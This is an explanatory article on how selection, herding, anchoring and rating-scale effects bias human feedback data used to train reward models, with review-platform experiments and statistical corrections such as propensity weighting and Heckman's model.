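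The rule also discards every pair in which the earlier comment won, even when it deserved to. The preferred comment in the dataset is therefore always the later one, and its writer could read what others had already said. A reward model isn't given the posting time, but it could learn to favour signs of a late reply, such as a mention of other comments.

Whether herding harms the reward model depends on what sets off the early votes. If pure luck decides 30% of pairs and the other 70% go to the better comment 80% of the time, the better comment wins

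0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

of all pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, its lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90 points. The reward model becomes less sure of itself but still ranks the comments correctly, and more data will reduce the remaining noise. Bias arises when early voters consistently favour something. Jokes and short comments, for example, take little time to read, so they may collect the first votes in a busy discussion. Position and herding would then multiply that advantage, and the reward model would learn that brevity and humour matter more than readers in general think they do.

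Keeping only pairs with a large difference in votes doesn't solve this problem, because early luck can also cause large leads. On Reddit, a single false up-vote made a post 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. The dataset records the ratio of the two comments' scores so that developers can leave out pairs with similar scores, but a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that many people independently preferred one comment.

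Developers continued for a time to use forum votes alongside other data. Touvron and colleagues trained the reward models for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on about 2.9 million comparisons. About half were Meta's own, roughly a million came from Stack Exchange, and 75,000 came from the Stanford dataset. The team started with the public data while collecting its own, then kept some of the public data because they saw no harm from it.

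More recent datasets and pipelines that developers have described in detail, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer series and the work of Nie and colleagues on Meta's AI characters, rely on annotators and users instead of forum votes. Annotators and users can judge the kinds of answer that current models write, which old forum threads don't contain. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish full lists of their preference data, so forum votes may still have a small role in training some of those models.

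### Suggested labels

Annotators who don't see their colleagues' ratings may still see a model's suggestion. Developers sometimes have a model propose a label and ask a person to confirm or change it, which should be quicker than labelling from scratch. The suggestion can then act as an anchor, shifting the person's judgment towards it.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that people who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of sentences produced worse annotations than people who worked without one. Measuring the program against the corrected versions also overstated its accuracy. Matters of opinion leave more room for influence than grammar, which has fairly strict rules. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested such tasks in an experiment with 410 annotators. Suggestions from a language model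 made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels, and language models scored better when graded against these labels.

Kontalexi and colleagues' formula shows how anchoring differs from herding on a public site. The average x on a public site changes as new opinions arrive, so an early error can fade, whereas a suggested label stays the same for every annotator. If the suggestion is 5, the annotators' true mean is 3 and λ is 0.3 for everyone, the average label will be 3.6 no matter how many annotators the developer hires. The labels will also be 30% less spread out, so the annotators will seem to agree more, and a developer who judges quality by agreement would conclude that the suggestions had improved the data.

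An anchor can improve a label, for example when a suggestion points out a factual error that the annotator had missed. Developers can more easily tell whether an anchor helps or harms on questions with a checkable answer, because they can see whether people adopt wrong suggestions as readily as right ones.

### Names and reputations

People may also rate a model by what they have heard about it, so Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. Experiments on labels suggest that this precaution is worthwhile. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues asked people to judge texts written by people and by language models. The raters could not tell the two apart without labels, but they strongly preferred texts labelled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

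That experiment compared people with machines, not one model with another, so it gives only indirect evidence about brand names. It does show that a few words about a text's origin can change ratings of the same text. Users of a deployed chatbot know whose product they are using. If the product's reputation raises or lowers all their ratings by a similar amount, a reward model's ranking of answers to the same prompt won't change. But a comparison between products, or between an old version and a heavily advertised new one, could be misleading.

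### Pressure to agree and the value of unanimity

Annotators can't see their colleagues' labels, but they may know that someone will compare their work with a reference answer or with the majority. As with the quality checks on HelpSteer2, this gives them a reason to guess what others will say, so they can end up agreeing without directly influencing each other. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because researchers can't tell from a label whether the annotator was guessing what colleagues would say or giving a sincere opinion.

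Developers can also impose agreement afterwards, by keeping only the pairs on which all annotators chose the same answer. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B. Three independent annotators all choose A with probability p³ and all choose B with probability (1 − p)³. Among the unanimous results, the odds in favour of A are therefore

[p / (1 − p)]³.

If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which three annotators agree, A wins 77% of the results that remain. Its lead in the Bradley-Terry model triples, from 0.41 to 1.22 points. The filter triples the gap for every other pair too, so a reward model with enough data would rank all answers in the same order, but with gaps three times as large. The filter makes a slight majority look like a clear one, and it discards 72% of the labels for this pair.

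Nie and colleagues tested such a filter on preferences about how engaging an answer is. Three annotators independently judged each pair of answers from Meta's AI characters. The team then trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all three labels for every pair, or on one randomly chosen label for every pair. A pointwise reward model scores each answer by itself, while a pairwise model compares the two answers and picks the better one. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the annotators' labels in two test sets.

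| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from this data | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All three labels | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| One random label | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

On the unanimous test, the pointwise model scored 70.86% when trained on unanimous pairs and 70.96% when trained on single labels. The pairwise model did slightly better when trained on unanimous pairs than on single labels. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The algebra above predicts such a result, since these tests measure only which answer a model ranks higher, not by how much.

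The unanimous set was also smaller, because it left out every disputed pair. Its cleaner labels seem to have made up for the missing pairs, but the developer had to pay for three labels on every pair, including those it discarded. A single label on each pair gave the same accuracy for a third of the cost.

Annotator agreement mattered more in the test labels than in the training labels. Training barely improved the pointwise model's score on single labels, but raised it by about four percentage points on unanimous labels. Random disagreement between annotators had hidden most of the improvement. But pairs that everyone agrees on are also easier, and a model that always sided with the majority would do well on them, so the unanimous test is a poor measure of how a model handles answers that divide people.

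Nie and colleagues warn that their result concerns engagement, which is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. But if two annotators miss an error that a third catches, a unanimity filter discards the pair without anyone checking who was right. The team did use a consensus filter for another subjective task, deciding when a character should send an unrequested picture. They kept only examples where reviewers agreed that the moment was suitable and that the picture's description fitted the conversation.

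## Changing how ratings are collected

Review platforms have tried to keep bias out of the data by asking more customers for reviews, paying for reviews, hiding each side's feedback from the other, and rewording the rating scale. Researchers tested several of these changes in randomized experiments, which show cause and effect more clearly than most research on who writes reviews.

### Asking more customers

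Karaman studied a group of over 4,000 hotels that emailed guests a private survey with a ten-point scale. In 2014 the group began inviting a random quarter of the guests who completed the survey to also post a public review. The private scores include the opinions of guests who posted nothing. The table shows how likely guests were to post a review at three different private scores, calculated from the paper's statistical model of 389,789 guests.

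| Private score | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Invitations had the largest proportional effect on guests with moderate opinions. Without an invitation, guests who privately gave a 1 were more than six times as likely to post as those who gave a 7, but the ratio was 1.6 when guests were invited.

Inviting every guest to post a review didn't make the average rating more accurate. In a simulation of a typical hotel, guests' private scores averaged 4.41 on a five-star scale. Public reviews averaged 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone and 4.49 if it invited nobody. Invitations made the unhappiest and happiest guests about equally likely to post, but the happiest were still more likely to post than those in the middle. The happiest guests also far outnumbered the unhappiest, so the average stayed too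 high.

The study included only guests who had already answered the survey, about 2% of those who received it. People who have agreed to one request are more likely to agree to another, so inviting all guests would probably produce a much lower response rate. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* reports a similar benefit at four online retailers, where emails to a random sample of verified buyers brought in new reviewers and made the reviews more representative.

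Asking for reviews in one place may also reduce complaints elsewhere. Karaman estimates that invitations to post on the hotels' own website cut one-star reviews on TripAdvisor by 48% over about four months. The hotels in this test had sent invitations for only seven days, so such a large effect is hard to believe. Even if the effect is smaller, a developer who starts asking for ratings might see fewer unprompted thumbs-down and mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

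A developer can copy the hotel experiment by asking "Was this answer helpful?" under a random sample of answers. The thumbs ratings for BlenderBot and Meta's AI characters came from users who pressed the buttons without being asked. With random requests, the developer chooses which answers people are asked about and knows how many people didn't respond.

Refusals can still bias the result. In the earlier example, 80% of users were satisfied, but only 50% of thumbs ratings were positive because 2% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied ones responded. If a direct request raised these rates to 30% and 40%, then among 1,000 users, 240 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied ones would respond, for an apparent satisfaction rate of 75%. That is much closer to the truth, but the developer can't know this from the replies. The 680 users who didn't respond could all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied,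 so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 24% to 92%.

The developer can also choose which answers to ask about most often. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, point out that companies send requests to reviewers, while the benefits go to future buyers. A developer could send more requests about answers that users seldom rate, such as clarifying questions. If it records how likely it was to ask about each answer, it can later weight the replies to match its real traffic.

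### Requiring reviews and paying for them

Glassdoor is a site where employees review their employers. First-time visitors can view three items, such as salaries or reviews, before they must submit a review to see more. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues compared reviews written under this rule with voluntary ones, using a sample of 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016. After adjusting for differences in reviewers and employers, they found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five.

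Voluntary reviews averaged only 0.035 stars higher than required ones, but some industries changed order. Advertising and marketing ranked above consulting in voluntary reviews and below it in required ones. The same problem applies to reward models, because small differences in bias between kinds of answer can change which kind scores higher.

Glassdoor's *Give to Get* also found that the rule made reviews less extreme, but it found a larger drop in the share of one-star reviews (3.6 percentage points) than of five-star reviews (2.1 points). This implies that required reviews have a slightly higher average than voluntary ones. Both analyses found that voluntary reviews are more extreme, but they differ on whether those reviews push the average up or down.

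Some visitors leave the site instead of writing a review, so even the required reviews don't show what all employees think. Marinescu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 639 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who also had ordinary jobs. Some had to review their main employer to receive the study's $0.20 payment, and none of them refused. Others could decline and still be paid. The voluntary reviews were more negative than the required ones.

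Offering a bonus worth 75% of the payment raised the response rate and reduced this bias, and so did asking participants to think about how their review would help other people. The request is especially interesting for developers because it costs nothing. But each of the 12 conditions had about 53 participants, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

Airbnb tested paying for reviews on a much larger scale. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market*, studied about 655,000 listings that had guests but no reviews yet. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon.

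The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have written a review anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28. The additional reviewers had not been harsher in the past, but their trips were cheaper on average, which suggests that the coupon appealed most to people on a budget. Almost two-thirds of guests still didn't write a review, and guests who had complained to Airbnb remained less likely to write one than those who hadn't.

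The additional reviews had little effect on the market. Listings in the coupon group received slightly more bookings, but for shorter stays, so the number of nights booked and the revenue didn't measurably change. One reason is that other guests soon reviewed the same listings, so the median listing got its first review only six days earlier in the coupon group than in the other group. Airbnb also didn't show an average until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star, which hid small differences.

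Neither reason applies to a reward model, which learns from every rating and doesn't round the result. Extra ratings could therefore help a developer even though they didn't help Airbnb. Their quality is a greater concern. Fradkin and Holtz found that guests who wrote reviews for a coupon had had worse stays than guests who voluntarily gave the same number of stars, so the coupon brought in lower ratings that were still too generous. Chatbot users who rate answers to earn credits may be just as careless.

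Developers can pay annotators to judge a random sample of real conversations, so that the ratings don't depend on which users choose to give them. If annotators would approve of 80% of all answers, a sample of 1,000 answers would estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. Similarly, Meta's researchers had crowdworkers judge both rated and unrated messages from BlenderBot.

But annotators judge answers to other people's questions, which may be why BlenderBot's crowdworkers disagreed with its users so often. They may also lack the knowledge to check an answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), annotators checked revised answers to difficult questions, including software and mathematics problems, and marked 16 of 110 as outside their expertise. Self-selection can return if the developer samples only from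 users who agree to let strangers read their conversations.

### Hiding feedback until both sides have written

Until July 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so a host could read a guest's complaint and criticise the guest in return. Airbnb then began withholding both reviews until each side had written one or the deadline had passed.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested the new rule in an experiment. People wrote more reviews, either because they were curious about what the other side had written or because they wanted their own feedback to become visible. They also retaliated less and returned fewer favours, which lowered ratings slightly. The rule didn't make guests any better at avoiding poor listings. Safari cites later research that found the rule also changed how much information review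 text contained.

Chatbot users have little reason to fear retaliation for a thumbs-down, so this remedy addresses a problem that mostly doesn't arise when people rate language models. A complaint typed into the conversation is slightly different, because the chatbot can dispute it in its reply.

Curiosity is more useful to developers. Arena reveals the models' names only after a person votes, which also gives people a reason to vote.

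### Rewording the scale

For 90 days in 2018, Garg and Johari tested new wording on the labour market whose scores had risen by a star. After a job ended, the site randomly assigned each client one of six versions of an optional extra question about the freelancer, or no extra question. In total, 66,755 clients submitted feedback. Each version had six possible answers, scored from 0 to 5 in the table.

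| Possible answers | Mean |
|---|---|
| Numbers from 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Comparison with the client's expectations | 3.34 |
| Comparison with other freelancers the client had hired | 3.76 |
| The same comparison, with a note that it would not affect the freelancer's score | 3.78 |
| The same comparison, with the answers in random order | 3.46 |

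On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5 out of 5, while the top answer made up at most 35.8% of ratings on any verbal scale. The numeric and adjective versions asked exactly the same question, so the difference between them comes from the answer options. Raters who have come to treat five stars as "acceptable" may still hesitate to call someone the best freelancer possible. Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made no clear difference, perhaps because the question was already private.

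The reworded scores also held steady over the 90 days, whereas the average numeric score rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the first three months after the site introduced it in 2007. This comparison is weaker than the one between versions, since the two periods were 11 years apart. The 2018 numeric question couldn't provide a better comparison because its scores started close to the maximum.

Some inflation remained. Among clients who gave at least ten ratings during the test, scores rose with experience, by as much as a point after 100 ratings. New clients kept the site's overall average from rising. A developer that employs the same annotators for months wouldn't have new raters to offset the rise, and a paid annotator can easily give 100 ratings.

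The verbal scales also better predicted whether a client would rehire a freelancer. A client who gave the top answer when comparing a freelancer with others was 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire that person, compared with 1.18 times for a client who gave a 5 on the numeric scale. Part of this gain is automatic, because a top answer that fewer freelancers receive will select better ones. But the lower levels also became more useful, because the rehire rate declined gradually from one level to the next on the verbal scales, whereas clients almost never rehired a freelancer they had rated below 5 on the numeric scale.

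A developer can need far fewer ratings to compare two answers when raters give the top score less often. Suppose that one answer's odds of getting the top score are 1.74 times another's, as in the earlier example. The developer needs about 390 ratings of each answer to detect the difference if the weaker answer gets the top score 80.6% of the time, but only about 210 of each if it gets the top score 35.8% of the time.

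Rewording suits the scales that annotators use, but it can't help with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which have no levels between good and bad. Some developers already label their scales with words, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3. But NVIDIA's annotators had no numeric scale alongside the words, so their ratings can't show whether the wording made a difference.

If a rating scale's wording refers to past experience and users compare each answer with the ones they usually get, their standards will rise as models improve. The average rating could then stay steady over a year even if the models improved a lot. The scale can still distinguish between two current models.

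### Checking whether users pay attention

When ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, self-selection biases the results only if users who prefer one answer are more likely to respond than users who prefer the other. But some users may click on either answer just to continue the conversation.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify users who rate carelessly. They argue that people are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to judge carefully. An employer can test annotators with questions it knows the answers to, or ask the same question twice, but a chatbot company can't easily do either because users decide what to ask. Cai and Li instead have users compare answers from two models, one stronger than the other. A user who rarely prefers the stronger model's answer may be choosing at random.

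Let p(x) be the share of the whole population that would prefer the stronger model's answer to prompt x. Suppose that a user chooses as the population would with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The chance that this user picks the stronger model is

η × p(x) + (1 − η) × ½ = ½ + η × (p(x) − ½).

Averaging over prompts gives

P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½),

where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win if everyone paid attention. If μ is 80%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 40 of 50 comparisons, and a user who always guesses picks it in about 25. Someone who pays attention half the time picks it in 32 or 33.

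The method works best when the models differ greatly. With a μ of 60%, the attentive user would pick the stronger model only about 30 times out of 50, which a guesser could easily do by luck. Telling the attentive user from the guesser equally well would take nine times as many comparisons as with a μ of 80%. But a larger gap between the models means the company must show its users more poor answers.

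The choices alone can't determine both η and μ. If the stronger model wins 60% of comparisons, all users may be fully attentive (η = 1) and μ may be 60%. But μ could also be 100%, with everyone paying attention only 20% of the time (η = 0.2), because ½ + 0.2 × ½ is also 60%. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ, or ruling out implausibly high values of μ in advance.

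An error in μ matters less if the company only needs to rank its users, because it scales everyone's estimated η by the same factor and doesn't change their order. In their main experiments, Cai and Li kept the 80% of users with the highest estimates. When everyone has made the same number of choices, this removes the fifth of users who picked the stronger model least often.

The experiments used a reward model to simulate 400 users, with no human participants. Each simulated user made 50 choices, picking the answer with the higher reward score when it was paying attention and picking at random otherwise. Cai and Li then trained a language model on these choices using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model beat its original version for each pair of models used to write the answers.

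| μ | All users | Users with high estimated attention | Users with high true attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering recovered more than half of the possible gain when one model was clearly stronger, and none when the same model wrote both answers. In four comparisons that varied the prompts and the mix of users, filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points.

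Real users would supply less evidence, since few may ever make 50 choices. Arena's early visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, and ChatGPT shows paired answers only occasionally. Cai and Li also model each person's level of attention as fixed, though they note that users may read long answers less carefully than short ones.

### Careless users or unusual tastes

The formula compares each user with the population, so it can't distinguish a careless user from an attentive one with a minority taste. Suppose everyone pays full attention, and four-fifths of users pick the stronger model 80% of the time. The other fifth like short answers, which the weaker model writes, and pick the stronger model 50% of the time. Overall, the stronger model wins 74% of comparisons.

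The formula gives the users who like short answers an η of zero, as if they had chosen at random. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of users would remove all of them and no one else. The stronger model's win rate in the remaining data would rise from 74% to 80%, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry model from 1.05 to 1.39 points. A language model trained on the remaining choices would learn less about the appeal of short answers. Hiring only annotators who agree with a company's researchers causes the same distortion.

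A user who picks the weaker model in 35 of 50 comparisons almost certainly has a real preference, because someone choosing at random would pick it 35 or more times only about once in 300 attempts. But the method doesn't allow η to fall below zero, so it classifies this user as completely inattentive.

The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because every attentive user's preferences came from a single reward model. They show that the filter removes careless users when everyone else agrees. Cai and Li acknowledge that users ask about different subjects, and suggest estimating μ for each subject. That would protect a programmer whose questions both models answer equally well, but not someone who wants shorter answers on every subject.

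Before discarding any raters, a developer could check whether each person's past choices help to predict their later ones. If they do, for example because the person usually picks the shorter answer, that person is probably reading the answers. The exception is someone who usually clicks on the left-hand answer whatever it contains, who is predictable but probably isn't reading.

Cai and Li also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. If the reward depended on η, users would have a reason to guess which answer most people prefer, which would make their choices less independent.

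### Reading feedback from replies

People often react to an answer in their next message, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or asking the question again. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend looked for such reactions in 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, and found them in 77, or about a third. Thumbs ratings appeared in a smaller share of conversations with Google's coding assistant and with BlenderBot.

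Replies still leave out many users. The sample included only conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, but about two-thirds of the conversations in the full collection consist of a single question and answer. Those conversations don't show whether the user left satisfied or gave up.

As with Google's programmers, the feedback is heavily negative, with about 15 criticisms for every positive remark. If 80% of users were satisfied, that ratio would mean that dissatisfied users were 60 times as likely to express their opinion. But part of the imbalance arises because the researchers counted requests for clarification as mild criticism.

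Extracting the feedback automatically introduces further errors. The team had a language model search the conversations they had already labelled by hand. It marked 134 passages as feedback, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of the mistakes were debatable, such as a follow-up question that could have been either a new request or a sign that the first answer was incomplete.

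The researchers then trained three language models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently liked. Human judges preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had been trained only to continue text, not to chat, so training on randomly chosen answers from the same conversations might have helped almost as much. The comparison therefore doesn't show that choosing answers users liked caused the improvement.

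Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, concluded that this kind of feedback is a noisy signal for training. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback is useful but that the usual evaluation hides its value. They had a language model insert errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions and write feedback about them. In two separate runs, the model then revised each faulty answer, once with the feedback and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem, as judged by a stronger language model.

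| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The stronger model then compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the feedback. It often preferred the one written without feedback, even when only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem. In those cases, when the errors had been inserted, it chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. The stronger model could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases may include ties as well as wrong choices.

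The results for inserted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. When people checked whether a revision had fixed the problem, their agreement with the language model (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The test also somewhat favours the version with feedback, because it measures whether the revision dealt with a complaint that was given only to that version.

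Both conclusions can be right, because they concern different uses of the feedback. A complaint can help a model fix its current answer and still be a poor training label for other users. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Most of the others reflected personal needs. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. A reward model that counted the original recipe as a bad answer would learn to penalise recipes that are good for people who eat meat.

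Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that language models are worse at judging answers to problems they can't solve on their own. The larger model picked the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error on its own, but 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. Developers who replace users' opinions with a language model's are therefore most likely to miss an error when the user knows something the model doesn't.

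## Correcting for missing ratings by statistics

A developer may have years of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and records of copied responses, but no way to go back to the users who left neither. Statistical corrections try to estimate how those users would have rated the responses. The collected ratings alone aren't enough to determine this, so every correction also relies on an assumption about who stays silent or on data from another source, and the result is only as good as that assumption or data.

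### Silence as evidence

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002 on eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale. Buyers left feedback in 68% of the auctions, and 99% of that feedback was positive. But they estimate that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, a figure they derived largely from the traders who left no feedback.

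The method uses the seller's feedback as a clue to the buyer's experience. Buyers left no feedback in 26% of sales where the seller's feedback was positive and 71% of sales where it was neutral or negative, so silence was far more common in sales that had gone wrong.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a pattern can reveal hidden opinions. Suppose that when sellers praise the buyer, 72% of buyers post praise, 2% post a complaint and 26% stay silent. When sellers complain, 16% of buyers post praise, 16% post a complaint and 68% stay silent. Let g be the chance that a satisfied buyer posts and d the chance that a dissatisfied buyer does, and assume that everyone who posts is honest. Each posted praise then stands for 1/g satisfied buyers and each complaint for 1/d dissatisfied ones. Together they must account for all the buyers:

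0.72/g + 0.02/d = 1

0.16/g + 0.16/d = 1.

The only solution is g = 0.8 and d = 0.2, so 90% of the buyers whom sellers praised were satisfied, compared with 20% of those whom sellers complained about.

The basic eBay model works similarly but distinguishes good, mediocre and bad outcomes. It estimates that satisfied buyers posted feedback 82% of the time, very dissatisfied buyers 41%, and mildly dissatisfied buyers less than 2%. The unreported opinions were thus mostly mild disappointments. Dellarocas and Wood prove that the data determine a single answer if traders either report their experience truthfully or stay silent. If traders might post any feedback after any outcome, many answers fit the data equally well.

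The equations also assume that a buyer's decision to post doesn't depend on what the seller posted. But eBay traders could see each other's feedback and often reciprocated. This can make both sides of a sale stay silent together more often, even if everyone is satisfied. If buyers and sellers had stayed silent independently, neither would have posted in about 7% of sales, but the actual figure was 12%. The researchers' most detailed model uses the timing of each post to account for reciprocity. It lowered the estimated share of satisfied buyers only from 81.5% to 78.9%, so reciprocity doesn't seem to explain the result.

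A greater weakness is that the estimate of hidden dissatisfaction depends heavily on only 354 neutral or negative comments from buyers. Also, 81% of the sellers' negative comments were about buyers who never paid. Such a buyer may stay silent out of embarrassment or indifference, and the model would attribute that silence to the wrong cause. The eBay records don't show what silent buyers thought, so they can't confirm the 78.9%.

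Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, accounted for missing ratings more simply, by dividing each eBay seller's number of positive ratings by the seller's total number of transactions, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each have 98 positive ratings and two negative ones, but one made 125 sales and the other 200. Both have 98% positive feedback, but the new measure gives them 78% and 49%.

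This measure treats every silent buyer as dissatisfied, so it underestimates satisfaction. For the coin auctions it would be 67%. It still ranks sellers correctly if satisfied buyers are equally likely to rate each seller, because it equals q × a, the share of satisfied buyers times their response rate. A developer could use it to compare two versions of a model on the same kind of traffic, provided neither version's style prompts more reactions. It would be misleading for comparing clarifying questions with final answers, since satisfied users rarely rate the questions.

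Dellarocas and Wood's method needs feedback from both sides, and a chatbot doesn't rate its users. But the equations in the example need only two groups of answers that differ in quality but whose users have the same g and d. The groups could be topics, and researchers at Cisco tried a version of this idea.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If users rate some kinds of answer less often than others, a developer can give those ratings more weight. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each rating by one divided by its chance of being observed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 coding answers and 1,000 chat answers. Of the coding answers, 80% satisfy the user and 10% get a rating, while for the chat answers the figures are 60% and 2%. Assume for now that, within each type of answer, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating.

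| | Coding | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ratings | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Positive ratings | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Weight of each rating | 10 | 50 | |
| Weighted positive ratings | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |

The raw average is 92 out of 120, or 76.7%, which is too high because coding answers please more people and receive most of the ratings. The weighted average is 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%, which is correct.

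The correction makes the estimate noisier because 20 chat ratings now determine half of the result. The standard error, a measure of random error, rises from about 3.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Analysts often cap very large weights to limit this noise, but capping brings back part of the bias.

If the numbers of ratings stay the same but dissatisfied users respond twice as often as satisfied ones within each type, positive ratings fall to 67% for coding and 43% for chat. True satisfaction is still 70%, but the same weights now give an average of about 55%, which is further off than the raw average of 63%. The surplus of coding ratings had partly offset the shortage of positive ones, and weighting removed only the surplus. Correcting one bias but not another can therefore make an estimate worse.

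In post-stratification, the analyst calculates satisfaction within each group and then averages the groups according to their true size, here half of 80% plus half of 60%. The result is exactly the weighted average if the weights come from each group's own response rate. Opinion pollsters use this method to make a sample match the population. With many small groups, they often add a multilevel model, which pulls the estimate for a group with few responses towards the overall average.

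Finer groups help if they separate the requests that go well from those that go badly, but they can't correct for different response rates among people with the same request.

### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also predict how satisfied the silent users were, using a model fitted to the ratings. Doubly robust estimation combines such predictions with weights. For each answer, it calculates

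prediction + (rating − prediction) / propensity,

where the second part applies only if the answer has a rating. The average over all answers is the estimate.

Suppose the prediction is 90% for every answer, which is too high, but the propensities are correct. Among the 100 rated coding answers, the prediction implies 90 positive ratings, but there are only 80. Dividing the shortfall of 10 by the propensity of 0.1 gives 100 fewer satisfied users among the 1,000, which corrects the coding estimate to 80%. For chat, the prediction implies 18 positive ratings, but there are only 12. Dividing the shortfall of 6 by the propensity of 0.02 gives 300 fewer satisfied users, which corrects the estimate to 60%. The overall result is again 70%.

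If the predictions are correct, the shortfalls average zero, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. The analyst therefore needs only the predictions or the propensities to be correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. For example, a prediction of 90% for everything and a propensity of 6% for everything would give the raw average of 76.7% again.

When dissatisfied users respond twice as often as satisfied users, the imbalance makes both parts wrong. The model learns from the ratings to predict 67% for coding and 43% for chat, so there is no shortfall to correct and the estimate is again 55%.

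The term "doubly robust" also appears in research on a different problem. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a training method that works if either the preference model or the reference policy (the language model used as a baseline) is correctly specified. The method guards against assuming a formula for preferences, such as Bradley-Terry, that turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't address missing ratings.

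### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 for data in which selection depends on the outcome itself. It models the opinion and the decision to respond together. Suppose that opinions have mean m and standard deviation s, that people's inclination to respond also follows a bell curve, and that the two have correlation ρ. If a share P of people respond, the average opinion among them is

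m + ρ × s × λ(P), where λ(P) = φ(z) / P.

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share P of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. λ is 1.75 if 10% of people respond, 0.80 if 50% do, and zero if everyone does. A negative ρ means unhappy people are more inclined to respond.

To use the formula, the analyst needs something that changes the response rate without changing satisfaction. A random request for a rating can do this. Suppose that 10% of users rate an answer without a request and give it 3.47 stars on average, while 50% of those who get a request do so and give it 3.76. Then

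m + 1.75 × ρs = 3.47

m + 0.80 × ρs = 3.76,

which gives a true mean of about 4.0 stars and ρs of about −0.3. In effect, the method follows the rise in the average from 10% to 50% response and extends it to 100%.

Answer length couldn't replace the request, because it may affect satisfaction as well as the decision to rate. A request could also fail if it annoys people enough to lower their scores. Without a variable that affects only the decision to rate, the correction depends entirely on the curvature of λ. But λ is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the analyst could easily mistake selection for the effect of a feature of the answer.

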